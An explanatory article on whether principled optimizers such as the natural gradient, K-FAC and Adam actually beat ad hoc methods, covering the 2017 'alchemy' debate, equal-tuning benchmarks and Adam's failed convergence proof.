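# Do mathematically principled training methods outperform ad hoc ones? The record in optimization and reinforcement learning

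## What makes a training method principled or ad hoc?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training method is a procedure for adjusting them. Researchers derived some training methods from a stated objective or theorem. They found others by trial and error and kept them because they worked. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a proper theory is on its way, but they grant that current methods came largely from trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice.

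### Steps, policies and preferences

Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its data. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w* and predicts 2*w* when the right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. At *w* = 1 the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves *w* to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76. A learning rate of 0.3 moves *w* to 5.8, far past the correct value of 3, and increases the loss to 31.36. Practitioners call settings like the learning rate hyperparameters, and they call the search for good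 values tuning.

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent is the simplest optimizer. Adam, for years the default, also divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a run, but the result is too complex for them to understand.

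Reinforcement learning replaces the right answer with a reward, a score for what the system did. The system's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a thermostat as an example. Its actions are to switch the heater on or off, and its reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After much trial and error, it may settle on the policy of heating whenever the room is below 70°F. With a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

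Nobody can write down a formula that rewards good answers to open questions, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward learned from human preferences. Developers first train a model to follow requests, then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally train the request-following model to score well on the reward model. Because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, the last step also penalizes the policy (the model being trained) for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it was before that step. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

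Suppose the reference policy picks between two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. A policy that picks the better answer 90% of the time has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. RLHF maximizes expected reward minus β times this divergence. The best policy picks the better answer 73% of the time when β = 1 and almost always when β = 0.1.

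### Where a method sits on the scale

A principled method has an update rule derived from a stated objective or theorem. An ad hoc method, or heuristic, is one people adopted because it worked in trials, without deriving its rule. These are the ends of a scale, and most methods are hard to place on it.

Google researchers found the Lion optimizer by automated search through possible programs, as *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes. A year later, other researchers proved that Lion in effect minimizes the loss while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ, according to the literature review in *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025). Here λ is the strength of weight decay, a steady pull of the weights toward zero. The proof is a post hoc derivation, a justification that came after the method already worked and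 played no part in finding it.

Principled methods can also become more ad hoc. Several derivations, including the natural gradient's, call for a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a network of 1.2 billion weights, which is small by current standards, that matrix would have about 1.4 billion billion entries, too many for any training run to store. So engineers keep only the diagonal, cut the matrix into blocks, or recompute it only occasionally. Each shortcut is reasonable, but after three or four of them the derivation may no longer explain the update. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, went further and replaced its predecessor's derived constraint with a simple clipping rule.

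Some papers also contain mathematics that played no part in producing the method. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) calls these additions spurious theorems. Its best-known example is the convergence theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, which covers only a class of problems that excludes neural networks and whose proof later turned out to be wrong. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers tend to find them convincing. Theorems in a paper are therefore poor evidence that a method is principled unless they helped produce it.

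### Kinds of grounding

Derivations also differ in what they establish. A derivation can guarantee invariance, meaning that the update does not depend on arbitrary choices in how the network is parameterized. Gradient descent lacks this property. If the weight in the one-weight example is stored as *u* = 10*w*, the network predicts 0.2*u*, and its function and loss are unchanged. But a learning rate of 0.05 now moves *w* from 1 to 1.008 instead of 1.8, a step a hundred times smaller. The natural gradient is derived from the requirement that such changes in parameterization make no difference.

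A guarantee of improvement is a theorem that each update will not make the policy worse, provided the new policy stays close enough to the old one. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, starts from a theorem of this kind. The theorem's usefulness depends on how large a step it allows, since a bound that permits only tiny steps can be true but too restrictive to use in practice.

Convergence proofs show that the weights approach a solution as the number of steps grows, often on the assumption that the loss is convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl. Even under milder assumptions, the result can be far from useful in practice. For Lion, *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* cites a bound on the error proportional to √*d*/*T*^(1/4), for *d* weights and *T* steps. Halving that bound takes sixteen times as many steps, and for a billion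 weights √*d* is above 30,000. The bound shows that Lion eventually converges, but it doesn't help someone choose between Lion and Adam.

A proof that two procedures have exactly the same solution is a more practical kind of result, because the one that takes less compute can replace the other. DPO, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, is based on the claim that it has the same solution as RLHF.

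Other theories predict how training changes with scale. For example, mathematical work on very wide networks yields rules for how the best learning rate changes as a network grows, so engineers can tune a small model and carry the settings over to a large one. Simon and colleagues value such predictions because they are quantitative and experiments can contradict them, whereas a loose worst-case bound is compatible with almost any outcome.

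The remaining case is the post hoc derivation, which is more common than textbooks suggest. Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, lists examples in *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017). One is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was later interpreted as variational inference, a standard technique for approximating probability distributions. Huszár values these connections because they often let people improve or generalize a technique. That seems the right standard. A post hoc derivation deserves no credit for the original discovery, but it can deserve some for later work that builds on it.

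### Three tests

However principled a method is, we can ask whether people adopted it, whether it outperforms the others when all are tuned with equal effort, and whether it works for the reason its derivation gives.

Adoption is easiest to observe but hardest to interpret, since a method can spread because it takes little compute, is easy to code, or is already in the software library.

Equal tuning matters because a method can appear better just because it was tuned more carefully. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, investigated why many new optimizers had been reported to train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard variant of Adam, yet had mostly not replaced it. Many of the papers had used a training recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast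 on a model of 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues then tuned eleven optimizers one setting at a time, repeating the process until nothing improved. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion weights the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. Using identical settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

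Even with equal tuning effort, though, a ranking of optimizers is always specific to a tuning budget and a range of settings. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi, Shallue and colleagues, 2019) overturned published rankings by changing the range of settings searched. It also points out that some optimizers include others as special cases. Adam can imitate gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past gradients), so with unlimited tuning it should never do worse, but on a small budget its extra settings may make it harder to tune. Comparisons that don't report the budget and range deserve less trust.

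Testing the stated reason for a method takes a different kind of experiment, in which researchers remove or vary the part that, according to the derivation, produces the benefit, and check whether the benefit changes too. Batch normalization remained in wide use after its stated reason failed such a test. The method rescales the signals inside a network so that they have a standard mean and spread within each batch of training examples. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way each layer's inputs keep changing as earlier layers learn. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that the original paper never said how to measure this shift, and that later papers repeated the explanation as established fact. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) tested the explanation and found no link between the gain in performance and any reduction in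 the shift. In one sense, the method might not reduce the shift at all. The paper's own explanation is that batch normalization smooths the loss, which other ways of normalizing do as well or better. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method indispensable and its original motivation apparently invalid.

### The alchemy dispute

Batch normalization was also one of the examples in the talk that brought this argument into the open. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received the "test of time" award at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. The theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarizes his complaint as being that the field was accumulating tricks that worked well but that nobody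 properly understood. Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi as saying that "alchemy worked", since it produced metallurgy, dyes and glass, though it also promoted a belief in leeches. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care or take part in public debate.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that artifacts have nearly always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before aerodynamics. Neural networks were another of his examples. Because they had no guarantee of convergence, researchers had dropped them for more than ten years, even though they worked, and had turned to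 methods that allowed proofs. LeCun likened this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

This is a strong argument against demanding theory first, but it is less informative about the value of theory once it exists. Simon and colleagues tell the same story about engines and airplanes, and add that aerodynamics later led to better aircraft.

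In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the trouble lay in teaching. He said newcomers were shown whole models that worked as if by magic, when they needed simple experiments and simple theorems about the parts. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht put experiments ahead of mathematics. By rigor they mainly meant controlled experiments like a physicist's, as opposed to "trying things until they work". They also corrected the talk, saying that one of its examples of unstable training was an ordinary software bug and that Rahimi, from stage fright, had left out a sentence admiring how well batch normalization works.

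According to the addendum, practitioners also adjust their network designs until gradient descent or Adam can train them, so the surviving designs suit the established optimizers. A new optimizer may then lose to Adam, even with equal tuning, because people selected the networks for working with Adam. It is hard to know how large this effect is, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating such a loss as a refutation of the new optimizer.

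Neither side wanted to ban methods that lacked a theory, so they were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, Huszár is comfortable with non-rigorous methods as long as they are tested rigorously, but he thinks there is a problem whenever a method works for reasons other than the ones its inventors gave. The next year, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed, among other remedies, removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which mattered. The argument has continued, and Kolter (2024) offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop.

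Philosophers of science have since taken an interest in rigor in AI. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026), a chapter in a Routledge volume on the philosophy of rigor, distinguishes conceptual rigor (clear terms), epistemic rigor (knowledge of why things work and when they will stop working) and operational rigor (reliable performance). Aircraft engineers get their operational rigor largely from theory. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that in deep learning operational rigor substitutes for a theory that nobody has, since developers can improve results on a benchmark without knowing why the improvements work. Medicine also relies on partial understanding, but it isn't called alchemy. Nguyen attributes the difference to the fact that researchers cannot split a network's behavior into levels, as biologists can with cells and molecules, and that the features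 networks learn are hard to interpret.

On this account, a derivation is not epistemically rigorous just because it is mathematical. Nguyen credits convergence results for simple problems, which make it plausible that gradient methods will work on harder ones, and theories of wide networks, which predict good training settings for sizes nobody has tried yet. Many other explanations in the field are post hoc, and several may fit the same behavior equally well. Nguyen thinks operational rigor is not enough for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values of their designers or of humanity. Benchmarks measure what a system can do, but alignment also depends on what it must not do, including under conditions its training never covered.

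## Did the natural gradient deliver what its derivation promised?

The natural gradient is near the principled end of the scale. Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician who studied the geometry of probability distributions, set it out in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998). Ordinary gradient descent measures a step by how far the weights move, but a tiny change in one weight can affect a network's predictions far more than a large change in another. Amari's method instead measures a step by how much the predictions change.

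### From a limit on KL divergence to an update rule

Suppose the network outputs probabilities, as a classifier or a language model does. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss and δ the step, which lists the change to each weight. A small step changes the loss by about *g*·δ, the sum over all weights of slope times change. That expression doesn't limit the size of δ, so the derivation requires that the KL divergence between the network's predictions before and after the step not exceed a small number ε.

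The KL divergence is zero when δ is zero and never negative, so it starts out flat and then grows with the square of the step:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ*F*δ

Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight. The entry for two weights is the product of the derivatives of an output's log-probability with respect to each weight, averaged over inputs from the data and outputs sampled from the network's own predictions.

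It remains to minimize *g*·δ within the limit. At the best step the gradient and the constraint balance, so *g* + μ*F*δ = 0 for some positive number μ. Solving for the step gives

δ = −(1/μ) *F*⁻¹*g*

The natural gradient is *F*⁻¹*g*. The factor 1/μ depends on ε, and in practice people treat it as a learning rate. If the limit applied to the ordinary length of δ instead, *F* would drop out and the same argument would give gradient descent.

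Invariance follows from the chain rule. Suppose we describe the same network with different parameters, and let *J* be the matrix that converts small changes in the new parameters into changes in the old ones. In the new parameters, the gradient is *J*ᵀ*g* and the Fisher matrix is *J*ᵀ*FJ*. The natural gradient is then *J*⁻¹*F*⁻¹*g*, and multiplying by *J* converts it back to *F*⁻¹*g*, the natural gradient in the old parameters. In the one-weight network, switching from *w* to *u* = 10*w* no longer changes the step, because the Fisher information shrinks a hundredfold, which cancels the effect of the rescaling.

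The same thing happens with a less trivial change of description. Suppose a model gives a coin a probability *p* = 0.1 of landing heads, but half of the observed tosses are heads. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tosses. Two programmers train the model with a learning rate of 0.01. One stores *p* itself, and the other stores the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is about −2.2.

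| | Stored as *p* | Stored as log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −4.44 | −0.40 |
| *p* after a plain gradient step | 0.1444 | 0.1004 |
| Fisher information | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| Natural gradient | −0.40 | −4.44 |
| *p* after a natural gradient step | 0.1040 | 0.1041 |

The plain steps differ by a factor of more than 120, although the coin, the data and the learning rate are the same. The natural steps agree to within 0.0001, but only to first order in the learning rate. With a learning rate of 1, the programmer who stores *p* lands exactly on the right answer, 0.5, while the one who stores log-odds overshoots to 0.90.

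The derivation gives the best direction for a very small change in the predictions. It doesn't determine how far to go or guarantee that training will take fewer steps, let alone less time. In *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (2015), James Martens and Roger Grosse report that steps short enough to be safe are often too short to be useful.

The hope that the natural gradient would be fast came mostly from reading the same formula as a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) showed that, for the usual losses, the Fisher matrix equals the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates this curvature. The method models the loss as a bowl and steps toward the bottom, taking long steps in directions where the bowl curves gently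 and short steps where it curves sharply.

### K-FAC

Computing *F*⁻¹*g* exactly means solving a system with one equation per weight. The University of Toronto's course notes *Second-Order Optimization* (2021) call this impractical for all but the smallest networks. Martens and Grosse proposed K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) as an approximation.

K-FAC first groups the weights by layer. Its simpler version ignores all interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the Fisher matrix per layer. These blocks are still too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block has a trillion entries.

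For a single example, the gradient for the weight that connects an input to an output is *a* × *g*, where *a* is the input's value and *g* now stands for the slope of the loss with respect to that output. Each entry of the Fisher block is therefore an average of the product of two input values and two output slopes. K-FAC's next approximation is to average the product of the input values and the product of the output slopes separately, then multiply the two averages.

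K-FAC's estimate would be exact if the input products were statistically independent of the slope products. If they aren't, it can be badly wrong. Suppose *a*² is 4 and *g*² is 0 on half the examples, and the reverse on the other half. The true average of *a*²*g*² is 0, but K-FAC multiplies the separate averages of *a*² and *g*² and gets 2 × 2 = 4.

In return, the block becomes a Kronecker product, *A* ⊗ *G*, which is the large matrix made by replacing every entry of *A* with that entry times the matrix *G*. *A* holds the averages for the inputs and *G* those for the output slopes. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so K-FAC only has to invert two matrices of 1,000 rows each. Together they have two million entries, compared with a trillion in the full block.

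Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that any realistic assumptions would make it exact. To support using it, they compare the exact and approximate matrices for a small digit classifier and show that the approximation captures the coarse structure. According to the literature review in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026), the approximation is exact, up to a constant fact, in networks without nonlinearities.

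The last ingredient is damping. The bowl model fails far from the current weights, and where *F* is nearly zero, its inverse produces enormous steps. The standard remedy is to shorten those steps by adding a small number λ to the diagonal of *F*. But *A* ⊗ *G* plus a diagonal is no longer a single Kronecker product and is harder to invert. K-FAC therefore adds one number to the diagonal of *A* and another to the diagonal of *G*, chosen so that their product is λ. Multiplying this out produces two extra terms that aren't in the theory.

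Martens and Grosse adopted the shortcut to save computation, then noticed that it often worked better than the correct version, for reasons "still somewhat mysterious to us". They found the full damping scheme, which also rescales each step using the exact Fisher matrix, by trial and error. They say that powerful second-order methods usually fail completely without good damping. They also proved that K-FAC keeps some of the natural gradient's invariance. For example, it makes no difference whether a network uses the logistic or the tanh function, two common nonlinearities that differ only by shifting and scaling. But the proof assumes that damping is absent or negligible, so it doesn't strictly cover the algorithm people run.

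Other savings, such as recomputing the inverses only every 20 steps, reduce the computation per update to at most several times that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a small random batch of data.

### The record against SGD

Martens and Grosse compared K-FAC against SGD with momentum on three standard problems. Each problem was to train a deep autoencoder, a network that compresses images through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. Earlier researchers had tuned this version of SGD for the same problems. K-FAC made orders of magnitude more progress per step, and much more per second on a single graphics card. A more elaborate version of K-FAC, which accounts for interactions between neighboring layers, progressed 25% to 40% faster per step than the simpler one, but only moderately faster per second.

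Without momentum, K-FAC wasn't significantly faster than the baseline, which was SGD with momentum. K-FAC also used a batch size that grew from 1,000 examples to the entire training set over 500 steps, a schedule its inventors designed after watching how the method behaved. SGD used the best fixed batch size from a small range and took its other settings from a published recipe. The two methods therefore weren't tuned equally, though the gaps were probably too large for tuning alone to explain. The comparison also measured only training error.

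Splitting the work among many processors allows each step to use a very large batch, but SGD gains less and less as the batch grows. Because K-FAC makes fast progress per step, several researchers thought it would benefit more from large batches. Ma, Montague and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Inefficiency of K-FAC for Large Batch Size Training*, using image classifiers on two datasets and batches of 128 to 16,384 examples. For every batch size, they tried 64 combinations of settings for K-FAC and 64 for SGD. They also gave large batches more passes over the data, up to 800 instead of 100 on one dataset, so that these runs had time to converge.

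With equal tuning, K-FAC lost its advantage over SGD. It was about as accurate and gained less from larger batches. The comparison measured speed in steps, ignoring the time K-FAC spends inverting matrices, so K-FAC would have done worse on running time. Ma and colleagues also found that K-FAC had more settings to tune than SGD and was about as sensitive to them, although Martens and Grosse had described it as virtually free of tuning.

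The two results may differ because they come from different kinds of networks. Autoencoders of that era were notoriously hard to train, and curvature information may help most on such problems. The 2019 image classifiers used batch normalization, and researchers had developed networks like them with SGD in mind. This is the selection effect that Rahimi and Recht warned about, and it may have put K-FAC at a disadvantage.

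### Does K-FAC work because it approximates the natural gradient?

If K-FAC works because it approximates the natural gradient, then the exact natural gradient should work at least as well. For years this was hard to test, because nobody could run the exact method on a network of realistic size. In *Gradient Descent on Neurons and its Link to Approximate Second-Order Optimization* (2022), Frederik Benzing of ETH Zurich tested this prediction by building on a trick from earlier work. A Fisher matrix estimated from 1,000 examples contains no more information than those examples provide, however many weights the network has. An algebraic identity therefore makes it possible to invert a matrix with only 1,000 rows instead, without any approximation.

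The main tests trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units to classify pictures of clothing. Benzing tuned each method separately for each experiment. K-FAC's training loss was roughly 10 to 20 times lower than the natural gradient's, even though Benzing computed the natural gradient exactly for each batch.

K-FAC still beat the exact natural gradient when Benzing restricted it to the current batch, so its win didn't depend on the extra data it normally gets by averaging its matrices over many batches. Estimating the exact method's Fisher matrix from up to 4,000 examples didn't close the gap either. In the cleanest test, Benzing cut the training set to 1,000 images and used all of them at every step, so the gradient, the Fisher matrix and its inverse were all exact. The exact natural gradient then clearly beat gradient descent, as expected from the theory, but K-FAC beat both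 by a wide margin.

Ignoring the interactions between layers didn't explain K-FAC's advantage either. K-FAC also outperformed the natural gradient in a network with only one layer, which has no such interactions, and it outperformed a version of the natural gradient that used exact layer blocks. Essentially all of its advantage came from the way it does damping, a shortcut that had puzzled its inventors. When Benzing gave K-FAC the theoretically correct damping instead, it did about as well as SGD.

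A numerical example suggests why. Take two directions in weight space. The output factor *G* is 0.0001 in both, but the input factor *A* is 1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Correct damping adds λ = 0.01 to the product of the factors, giving 0.0101 and 0.0100, so the method treats the directions alike, much as gradient descent would. K-FAC's shortcut adds 0.1 to each factor before multiplying, giving 0.110 and 0.011. This tenfold difference comes entirely from *A*, because the added 0.1 is a thousand times larger than *G*. But *G* is the only factor that depends on the loss, so without it K-FAC has no information about the loss's curvature.

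Benzing's explanation is that K-FAC approximates gradient descent on neurons, a simpler method that he calls FOOF and that uses *A* but not *G*. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its own gradient. FOOF computes the direction each neuron's output should move on every example, then solves for the weight change that comes closest to producing those movements.

One of Benzing's examples has a single neuron with two weights, both zero. The first training example has inputs (3, 1) and a target of 1, and the second has inputs (1, 0) and a target of −1. Gradient descent adds up the two examples' gradients and moves the weights in the direction (2, 1). That raises the output for the second example when it should fall, because the first example's larger inputs give it a larger gradient. FOOF solves for weights that fit both examples and reaches an exact solution, (−1, 4),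 in one step. The natural gradient would take the same step here, so the example shows only why FOOF can beat gradient descent. FOOF and the natural gradient differ in deeper networks and with other losses.

If K-FAC succeeds by resembling FOOF, removing *G* shouldn't hurt it. Benzing tested this by comparing, at every step of K-FAC's training, the progress it made with the progress it would have made without *G*. Dropping *G* did as well or better in every setting. Run on its own, FOOF usually trained faster than K-FAC, and each update took about two thirds as long. The exception was autoencoders, the problems on which Martens and Grosse had introduced K-FAC, where K-FAC did slightly better overall.

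The full-batch experiment shows directly that K-FAC doesn't succeed by being close to the natural gradient, at least on these problems. The claim that it succeeds by being close to FOOF is less secure, because it fits most of the evidence but not all of it. The experiments covered only small image networks and measured mainly training loss. The exact method ran with fixed damping and step sizes instead of Martens and Grosse's adaptive scheme, and they might have objected to that. But Benzing tried adaptive damping, automatic step sizes and their form of momentum with the natural gradient on two datasets, and none of them helped much.

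### Evidence on the other side

Ma and colleagues used the theoretically correct damping. If Benzing is right, that could explain why K-FAC did no better than SGD in their study. But they also compared the two kinds of damping, at batch sizes of 128 and 8,192, and found similar performance. The two studies used different networks and measures of success, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

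Convergence theory is more favorable to K-FAC. Zhang, Martens and Grosse proved in 2019 that both the natural gradient and K-FAC converge in very wide two-layer networks when only the first layer is trainable. In 2020 Karakida and Osawa showed that K-FAC converges as fast as the exact natural gradient in infinitely wide networks. In this limit each weight hardly moves during training, and the network behaves like a linear model, which makes the mathematics tractable. But equal convergence speed can't explain why K-FAC does far better than the exact method in practice. Benzing adds that the 2019 proofs leave out damping, so they don't describe the version of K-FAC that performs well.

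The most important evidence that curvature itself helps comes from language models. In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) asked how much better training could be if computation were unlimited. They trained models of 45 million and 150 million weights with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, which for these models equals the Fisher matrix. To avoid storing the matrix, at each step they replaced the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, then ran another optimizer, Muon, many times to minimize the approximate loss.

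With very large batches, this method reached the target loss in 54 steps, while SOAP, a strong recent optimizer, needed 292. Ignoring interactions between layers raised the count to 78, which suggests that K-FAC's first approximation loses fairly little. But each of the 54 steps contains many steps of Muon, the inner optimizer, and Abreu and colleagues present the method as a tool for analysis, not a practical optimizer. They add that they probably don't find the exact minimum at each step and that the choice of inner optimizer matters a lot. Some of the gain may therefore come from Muon.

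This doesn't support the usual explanation of K-FAC, because K-FAC wasn't among the methods they compared. It does count against concluding from Benzing's work that curvature is useless for training. Even in Benzing's experiments, the exact natural gradient beat gradient descent once it had the full data. The derivation may well point to a real advantage that K-FAC mostly fails to capture, while K-FAC has a different advantage that isn't part of the derivation.

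### Where people use it now

K-FAC did not become a standard way to train large language models. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) calls it elegant and effective but notes that computing the two factors for each layer, and especially inverting them, still takes a lot of computation for models with billions of weights spread over many machines. Its influence there is mostly indirect. For example, Shampoo, a later optimizer, also keeps two small matrices per layer. In reinforcement learning, the same derivation produced the natural policy gradient, a precursor to TRPO.

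Researchers do use K-FAC for more specialized training. In physics, *Attention is all you need to solve chiral superconductivity* (2025) uses it to train a neural network that represents the quantum state of a material. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) applies it to training that adds noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. Other work has moved in the direction Benzing recommended. *Simple Linear Neuron Boosting* (2025) also measures a step by the change in each neuron's output, without trying to approximate the Fisher matrix.

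K-FAC also has uses besides choosing training steps. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* applies it to problems in which one optimization is nested inside another, such as tuning the settings of a training run by estimating how they affect the trained network. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) cites work on influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affected a model's behavior. Both calculations require the inverse of the curvature matrix, so a method that only takes good training steps isn't enough.

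Benzing showed that K-FAC's damping shortcut breaks its link to the Fisher matrix, but he didn't measure how close the approximation is without the shortcut, so his results don't show that K-FAC is unsuitable for such purposes. He did raise the question for a related use, estimating how uncertain a network's weights are, and proposed a simple test: replacing *G* with the identity matrix and checking whether the estimates get worse.

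## Why did Adam outlast the failure of its convergence proof?

Adam became the default optimizer even though its convergence proof was wrong. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) counts nearly 250,000 citations of the paper that introduced Adam, and lists BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. By contrast, few people train large models with methods based on the natural gradient, although its derivation is sound.

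### From AdaGrad to AdamW

Adam descends from AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011 and derived from online learning theory. This theory studies algorithms that repeatedly pick weights, measure the loss on the next batch of data, and adjust the weights. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights, chosen in hindsight. In this theory, an algorithm converges if its average regret per step shrinks to zero.

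For gradient descent on one weight with convex losses, a standard bound is

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + (η/2) × (sum of squared gradients)

where η is the learning rate and D is the distance from the starting weight to the best one. The first term is large when η is too small, and the second is large when η is too big. The bound is lowest at η = D/√(sum of squared gradients). Nobody knows the future gradients, so AdaGrad uses the ones seen so far, separately for each weight:

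new weight = old weight − α × g/√(sum of squared gradients so far)

Here *g* is the current gradient and α is a constant. *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* (Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky, 2024) describes this as a general method for designing optimizers, in which one proves an upper bound for a family of algorithms and then chooses the member with the lowest bound.

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 on each of 100 steps, and another has a gradient of 1 only on the last step. On the last step, AdaGrad divides the first weight's gradient by 10 and the second's by 1, so the second weight moves ten times as far. This helps with data such as word counts, where most words are rare.

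But the sum never shrinks, so the steps keep getting shorter. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, note that AdaGrad performs worse for this reason on neural networks, where most gradients are nonzero at every step. In 2012 Tijmen Tieleman and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a remedy, RMSProp, in the lecture slides of an online course. RMSProp replaces the sum with a running average that gradually forgets old gradients:

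new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²

new weight = old weight − α × g/√v

This was the ad hoc step, since the regret bound gives no reason to forget anything.

Adam adds momentum:

new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g

It then divides *m* by 1 − β₁ᵗ and *v* by 1 − β₂ᵗ at step *t*, because both averages start at zero and would otherwise be too small early on. With m̂ and v̂ for the corrected averages, the update is

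new weight = old weight − α × m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, recommended α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a tiny ε that prevents division by zero. On the first step, m̂ equals *g* and √v̂ equals |*g*|, so each weight moves by almost exactly 0.001, however large its gradient is. Without bias correction, it would move about three times as far. Later steps are seldom much larger than α, and multiplying the loss by 100 has almost no effect on them because the factor cancels when m̂ is divided by √v̂. These properties make α fairly easy to choose, and they probably contributed more to Adam's adoption than any theorem did.

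Kingma and Ba also relate Adam to the natural gradient, noting that v̂ approximates the diagonal of the Fisher matrix but that Adam is more conservative because it divides by the square root of v̂. In the earlier one-weight network, storing *u* = 10*w* instead of *w* shrinks gradient descent's step in *w* a hundredfold and Adam's first step tenfold, but leaves the natural gradient's step unchanged. Adam's square root, which comes from AdaGrad's regret bound, therefore removes only half of the distortion on a logarithmic scale.

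AdamW, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter proposed in 2017, changes how Adam handles weight decay. People had usually added the decay to the gradient, so Adam divided it by √v̂ too, and weights with large gradients decayed less. AdamW shrinks the weights separately:

new weight = (1 − λα) × old weight − α × m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

### A problem on which Adam finds the worst answer

Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. Their theorem assumed convex losses and decreasing α and β₁, so, as they acknowledged, it did not cover neural networks. In 2018, Reddi and colleagues showed that the theorem is false even for convex losses.

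The counterexample by Reddi and colleagues has a single weight *x* between −1 and 1. The loss is *Cx* on every third step and −*x* on the other two, with *C* greater than 2. Over three steps the losses add up to (*C* − 2)*x*, so the best choice is *x* = −1. They set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + *C*²), which is 0.1 when *C* = 3. The running average *v* soon settles into a repeating cycle, and Heilman and Mohanty give formulas for its values. The table shows how far *x* moves on each step according to these formulas, in multiples of the learning rate and ignoring the limits at −1 and 1.

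| Slope of the loss | Gradient descent | Adam, β₂ = 0.1 | Adam, β₂ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.57 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.52 |
| −1 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.52 |
| Total (before rounding) | −1 | +0.68 | −0.52 |

With β₂ = 0.1, the large slope increases *v* on the very step where it appears, so Adam scales it down to about 1. By the next step, the average has lost most of that increase, and the small slopes count at nearly full size. The two small steps in the wrong direction together outweigh the one in the right direction, so the weight drifts to *x* = 1, the worst point available, and stays near it.

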